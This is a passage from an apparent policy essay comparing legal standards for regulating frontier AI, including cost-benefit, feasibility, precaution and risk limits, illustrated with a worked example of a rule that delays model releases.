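The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires pesticide residue on food to be "safe", which Keating calls the safe-level standard. Without considering cost, regulators must be reasonably certain that a person's total exposure will do no harm, and they add a safety margin for infants and children. The Clean Air Act uses a feasibility standard for hazardous air pollutants, under which regulators do consider cost. An industry must keep reducing a significant risk until the risk becomes insignificant or further reductions would threaten the industry's long-term survival.

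Suppose accidents with frontier models still kill 500 people a year under the illustrative rule. A stricter version would prevent 400 of these deaths for another $15 billion a year, and a ban would prevent all 500. A cost-benefit analyst would reject the stricter version, because preventing 400 deaths is worth only $4 billion. The feasibility standard would require the government to adopt the stricter version as long as developers could stay in business. The safe-level standard might require a ban on frontier models, if regulators considered a yearly risk of 1 in a million significant.

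The legal scholars Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner argue that no plausible moral theory supports the feasibility standard. Keating answers that avoiding serious harm takes priority. That may be a good reason to give safety more weight than its dollar value, but it doesn't explain why the limit on required spending should be an industry's survival. A very profitable industry would have to spend far more to prevent each death than a struggling one that was equally dangerous. The standard also ignores losses to customers and patients unless those losses threaten the industry.

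The safe-level standard is even harder to apply to AI, because it ignores every downside of a precaution, including any deaths it causes. Removing pesticide from food rarely deprives anyone of a cure, but a ban on frontier models could. Under this standard, regulators in the illustrative example would count the accident victims but ignore the patients who would go without a cure.

### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

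*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. The argument starts from the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The paper argues that treaties and courts have extended this principle from the environment to public health, and that states must follow it when they protect the right to life.

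The legal status of the precautionary principle is disputed. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. A stronger version, which would forbid a release until the developer proved its model safe, has even less support. Druzin and colleagues still think this version makes sense for AI, because developers have the best information about the danger.

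The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain and substantial, while experts disagree about whether it threatens humanity's existence. He would postpone regulation aimed at that threat until regulators know more. Waiting is reasonable when mistakes are reversible, but conclusive evidence of a catastrophic risk might come too late to prevent the catastrophe.

Some warnings do come earlier, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed, but people can miss them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Waiting for evidence is therefore safer if somebody has a duty to look for it.

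In *Rules for Robots*, the economist James Broughel also wants evidence before regulation. He warns against "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rulemaking, a phrase he takes from William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency. He complains that proposals to license advanced AI or create a new agency often lack evidence of both a problem and a remedy that works. He accepts that existential risks deserve priority, and perhaps more aggressive measures, if the danger proves large enough.

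Critics can fairly ask for evidence that a remedy works, even when the danger is uncertain. But a government can't easily produce evidence of the danger when developers hold most of it. Broughel's argument is therefore much stronger against a rule that delays releases than against duties to test models and report incidents, which would help produce the evidence he wants.

The precautionary principle is also hard to apply when both options could cause irreversible harm. In the illustrative example, patients die if the government delays releases, and other people die if it doesn't. *Radical Optionality* adds that the principle offers little guidance on what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks.

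Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, still accepts a version of it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Under his Anti-Catastrophe Principle, regulators should allow a large margin of safety and choose the cheapest way to achieve it. If an audit costing $2 billion and a delay costing $10 billion would each halve the same unknown risk, they should choose the audit. But the principle doesn't determine whether they should also impose the delay to reduce the risk further.

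The lack of a reliable probability does not rule out regulation. Lawfare points out that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification using estimates or guesses, though it considers AI even more uncertain.

### Limits on acceptable risk

A government could instead decide in advance how much risk people may face. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how this works in established safety practice. An organisation first sets criteria for acceptable risk, such as a goal that no single failure should kill anyone. It then estimates the risk and reduces it until it meets the criteria.

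Frontier AI has no agreed criteria of this kind. Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models, and that the technology changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus. The American state laws require developers to follow a safety framework that they write themselves.

Even an agreed limit would not account for how much good a model does or how much a precaution costs. If the limit on each person's added yearly risk of death were 1 in 100,000, the illustrative country would need the rule at any cost, because going without it adds 2 in 100,000. If the limit were 5 in 100,000, the country would not need the rule, despite its net gain of $8 billion. The government would also have to decide whether the limit applied to each model or to all of them together, since ten models that each added 1 in 100,000 would expose everyone to about 10 in 100,000.

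But a limit protects individuals as a total does not, and a government could apply one to its own rules as well as to developers. If it did, the illustrative rule would fail either limit, because it raises each seriously ill person's risk by a net 18 in 100,000.

### Why it matters who has the duty

All of these standards assume that a duty to make AI safer does make it safer. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that the effect can depend on which company has the duty. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use, such as screening patients. The developer chooses a level of safety, and the specialist can add to it. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

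In a simple version, the revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table shows what happens if the companies split the revenue equally.

| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
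| 0.49 from the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 from the developer, 1.00 from the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

When the government regulates only the specialist, the developer stops spending on safety because the specialist will have to make up the difference. The specialist complies because it still earns a tiny profit, and the product ends up less safe than it would be without a rule. In this example, any minimum safety level between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect, and the lowest of these minimums reduce safety by almost a quarter. A minimum slightly above 0.50 would raise safety even if only the specialist had to meet it.

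Without a rule, each of the two companies pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half the revenue from it, so both do too little. They would gain if both did more, but neither can trust the other to follow through. With suitable duties on both, safety doubles and both earn more. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

They prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak minimum safety standard imposed only on the specialist lowers safety. They also find this effect in computer simulations in which companies could invest in performance as well as safety. But their model leaves out bystanders and assumes that a specialist can replace any safety work the developer skips. A company that makes hospital software can check an AI model's medical answers, but it probably can't remove the AI model's ability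 to help design a weapon. For catastrophic risks, this is another reason to place the main duty on the developer, as the state laws do.

Weak rules could also affect later legislation. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* suggests that they might make stronger rules easier to pass, or might persuade people that the government has already done enough. The evidence doesn't show which effect is more likely.

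### Five requirements

Since every standard leaves something out, an assessment should give readers enough information to apply a different one. A government that wants to justify a mandatory frontier AI rule should meet five requirements:

1. Report the effects on each group.
2. Show deaths, money and rights separately as well as any total.
3. State the baseline.
4. Show the result under several ethical views.
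5. Reduce or compensate the largest individual losses.

In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) asks for much of the same information. Ruan says that before using any formula, analysts should state who benefits, compared with what baseline, how they weigh different people's gains, which losses no gain elsewhere can offset, and who will decide. The theory has no formula, so it can't rank two rules, but it is sensible to make these choices openly before calculating.

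The main objection to reporting effects by group is that it gives a false impression of precision. Analysts already struggle to work out who will pay for an AI rule, and some groups, such as LawAI, want US agencies to include future generations in their distributional analysis and use a discount rate of zero for irreversible effects. A benefit of $1 billion in 100 years is worth $1 billion today at a rate of zero, about $138 million at 2 percent, and about $1.2 million at 7 percent. A table that gave only one of these figures would be misleading. Analysts should publish a range and write "not estimated" where they have no basis for a number, since readers tend to assume that a missing group has no losses.

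A total can also make very different rules look equally good. Suppose another policy saved businesses $12 billion a year but caused 400 deaths. At a VSL of $10 million, its net gain would be $8 billion, the same as that of the illustrative rule. An official who saw only the total would not know that one policy spends money to save lives while the other saves money but causes deaths.

An assessment should publish the total as well as the separate figures, because officials who see the figures separately may weigh lives against money inconsistently. They might reject a rule that costs $2 million for each death prevented and accept one that costs $50 million. Claims about rights are easier to manipulate than these figures, because any group can describe its interests as rights. An assessment should therefore identify the law that creates each right and the people whose right the rule would protect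 or restrict.

The baseline raises a moral question about what people are entitled to, which determines who owes compensation, and a factual question about what developers would do without the rule. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. If the companies keep this promise, a rule requiring outside evaluation would achieve less than it appears to.

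If voluntary measures would prevent half of the 2,000 deaths in the illustrative example without reducing the rule's costs, the rule would have a net loss of $2 billion. If developers would also bear half of the costs voluntarily, and half of the delay to treatments would happen anyway, the rule would have a net gain of $4 billion. An agency that wants a rule can favor it by assuming that developers will break their promises, and an opponent can do the reverse. The best protection against such selective assumptions is to publish both results and the evidence for each assumption.

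An agency could also manipulate the comparison of ethical views by adding views until one supported the rule. The legislature could prevent this by choosing a short list of views before anyone knew the results. The comparison would require little extra research, because analysts who already have figures for each group mainly need to find out the size of the largest loss to any one person and whether the deaths would happen separately or in one catastrophe.

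Delay is a stronger objection to the assessment as a whole. If the assessment took six months and the illustrative rule was as good as it seemed, waiting would cost $4 billion and lead to a net 900 additional deaths. The effort put into an assessment should therefore depend on what the rule costs and whom it could hurt. An incident-reporting duty that costs $12 million a year and holds back no treatments needs only a short assessment. A government facing an urgent danger could adopt a temporary rule and make its renewal depend on a full assessment.

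### Redesigning the illustrative rule

The fifth requirement asks a government to change the rule itself. Suppose the government lets approved medical researchers use new frontier models before their general release. Deaths among the seriously ill from delayed treatments fall from 200 to 20 a year. But the exemption also creates some danger, so the rule prevents 1,800 accident deaths instead of 2,000. If the money costs stay the same, the redesigned illustrative rule has a net gain of

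$18 billion − $10 billion − $0.2 billion = $7.8 billion

| Group | Original net effect per head | Redesigned net effect per head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owners | −$400 | −$420 |
| Customers | +$100 | +$80 |
| Seriously ill | −$1,800 | −$20 |
| Others | +$200 | +$180 |

The delay now raises each ill person's yearly risk of death by 2 in 100,000, and the rule lowers it by 1.8 in 100,000, so the risk rises by 0.2 in 100,000 overall. Without the rule, a person who is not ill would face an extra risk of 1.8 in 100,000. On the ex ante view, which compares people's prospects, people who are not ill now have the strongest complaint about risk, and it supports the rule.

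The owners' complaint about money is probably weaker too. With the same income adjustment as before, $420 matters to an owner about as much as $84 does to a person earning $40,000, and that person's extra safety is worth $180. A contractualist who counted every dollar equally would still reject the rule because of the owners' losses.

The government could also compensate the ill for the small risk that remains. An increase in risk of 0.2 in 100,000 among 1 million people means two expected deaths a year. If hospitals could prevent deaths among the ill for $5 million each, $10 million of extra care would make this group as safe as it would be without the rule. Under the original rule, the same protection would have cost $900 million.

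| Method | Original rule | Redesigned rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Passes, +$8.0 billion | Passes, +$7.8 billion |
| Income weights, e = 1.4 | Passes, +$15.1 billion | Passes, +$14.9 billion |
| Ex ante, one complaint at a time | Fails | Passes |
| Ex post, one complaint at a time, separate deaths | Passes | Passes |
| Ex post, one complaint at a time, one shared catastrophe | Fails | Fails |

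If the danger is a single catastrophe, the redesigned rule fails the ex post test for the same reason as the original. It removes a yearly chance of about 1 in 56,000 that everyone dies, but it will almost certainly cause about 20 patients to die. To pass, it would have to cause no more than about one death every 56,000 years. Almost any rule that delayed a useful treatment would fail, which suggests that a government should report the result without treating it as a veto.

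The exemption saves 180 patients but leads to 200 other deaths. An analyst who maximised the total would reject it unless each death among the ill counted at least about 1.1 times as much as another death. Someone who counted years of life would object more strongly. If the patients would each gain 5 years and the accident victims would each lose 40, the exemption would save 900 years of life and lose 8,000. An ex post contractualist who lets numbers break ties would also prefer the original rule if the 200 extra deaths were separate accidents.

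The case for the exemption therefore depends on giving special attention to a large risk to a few people. The exemption takes safety worth $20 from each of 99 million people and spares each of the 1 million people who are ill a loss of $1,780. That seems a reasonable trade, but the government should not describe it as free.

Companies could also try to pass off commercial work as medical research. If such abuse reduced the deaths prevented by the redesigned rule from 1,800 to 1,020 and costs didn't change, the rule would still break even. A government could limit abuse by approving particular laboratories, recording how they use the models, and withdrawing access from any that break the conditions.

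### Who should decide when the views still disagree

Analysts can estimate how many people an exemption would save, but their expertise doesn't settle how much a large risk to one patient should count against small risks to many others. An elected legislature has a better claim to make that choice. Keating notes that the Supreme Court's decision in *Michigan v. EPA* appeared to create a presumption that rational regulation requires cost-benefit analysis, so if Congress wants an agency to protect the people with the most to lose even when this lowers the total benefit, it should say so in the statute.

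Voting alone would not protect the 1 million seriously ill people, because the 89 million who benefit from the original illustrative rule could easily outvote them. A legislature could commit in advance to sending back any rule that adds more than 1 in 100,000 to a group's yearly risk of death. It would then send back the original rule but not the redesigned one. This limit should not be an absolute veto, because having no rule also adds more than 1 in 100,000 to most people's risk. If a redesign could not solve the problem, legislators should hold a separate vote on the remaining loss and publish their reasons.

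The agency that applies the law should also be accountable for its decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies record each important decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and who made it. If something went seriously wrong, reviewers would check whether the person in charge had disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, rather than assume that a bad outcome proved a bad decision. The paper's example of how outcomes can mislead is a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

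A regulator could do something similar by blocking every model that might cause a scandal. The patients who died waiting would be much less visible than the victims of an accident, so the regulator should keep the same kind of record when it holds a model back as when it allows one. These records would help the public judge its decisions, though they would not show which ethical view was right.

No national legislature can speak for people abroad who share the risk. International law gives them limited protection by obliging states to cooperate. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2001 case in which an international tribunal said that Ireland and the United Kingdom should exchange information about the risks of a British nuclear fuel plant. A country with frontier developers could likewise share test results and incident reports with other governments, and let them comment before it adopts or rejects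 a rule. Those governments would not have a veto, but they could point out deaths the assessment had left out.
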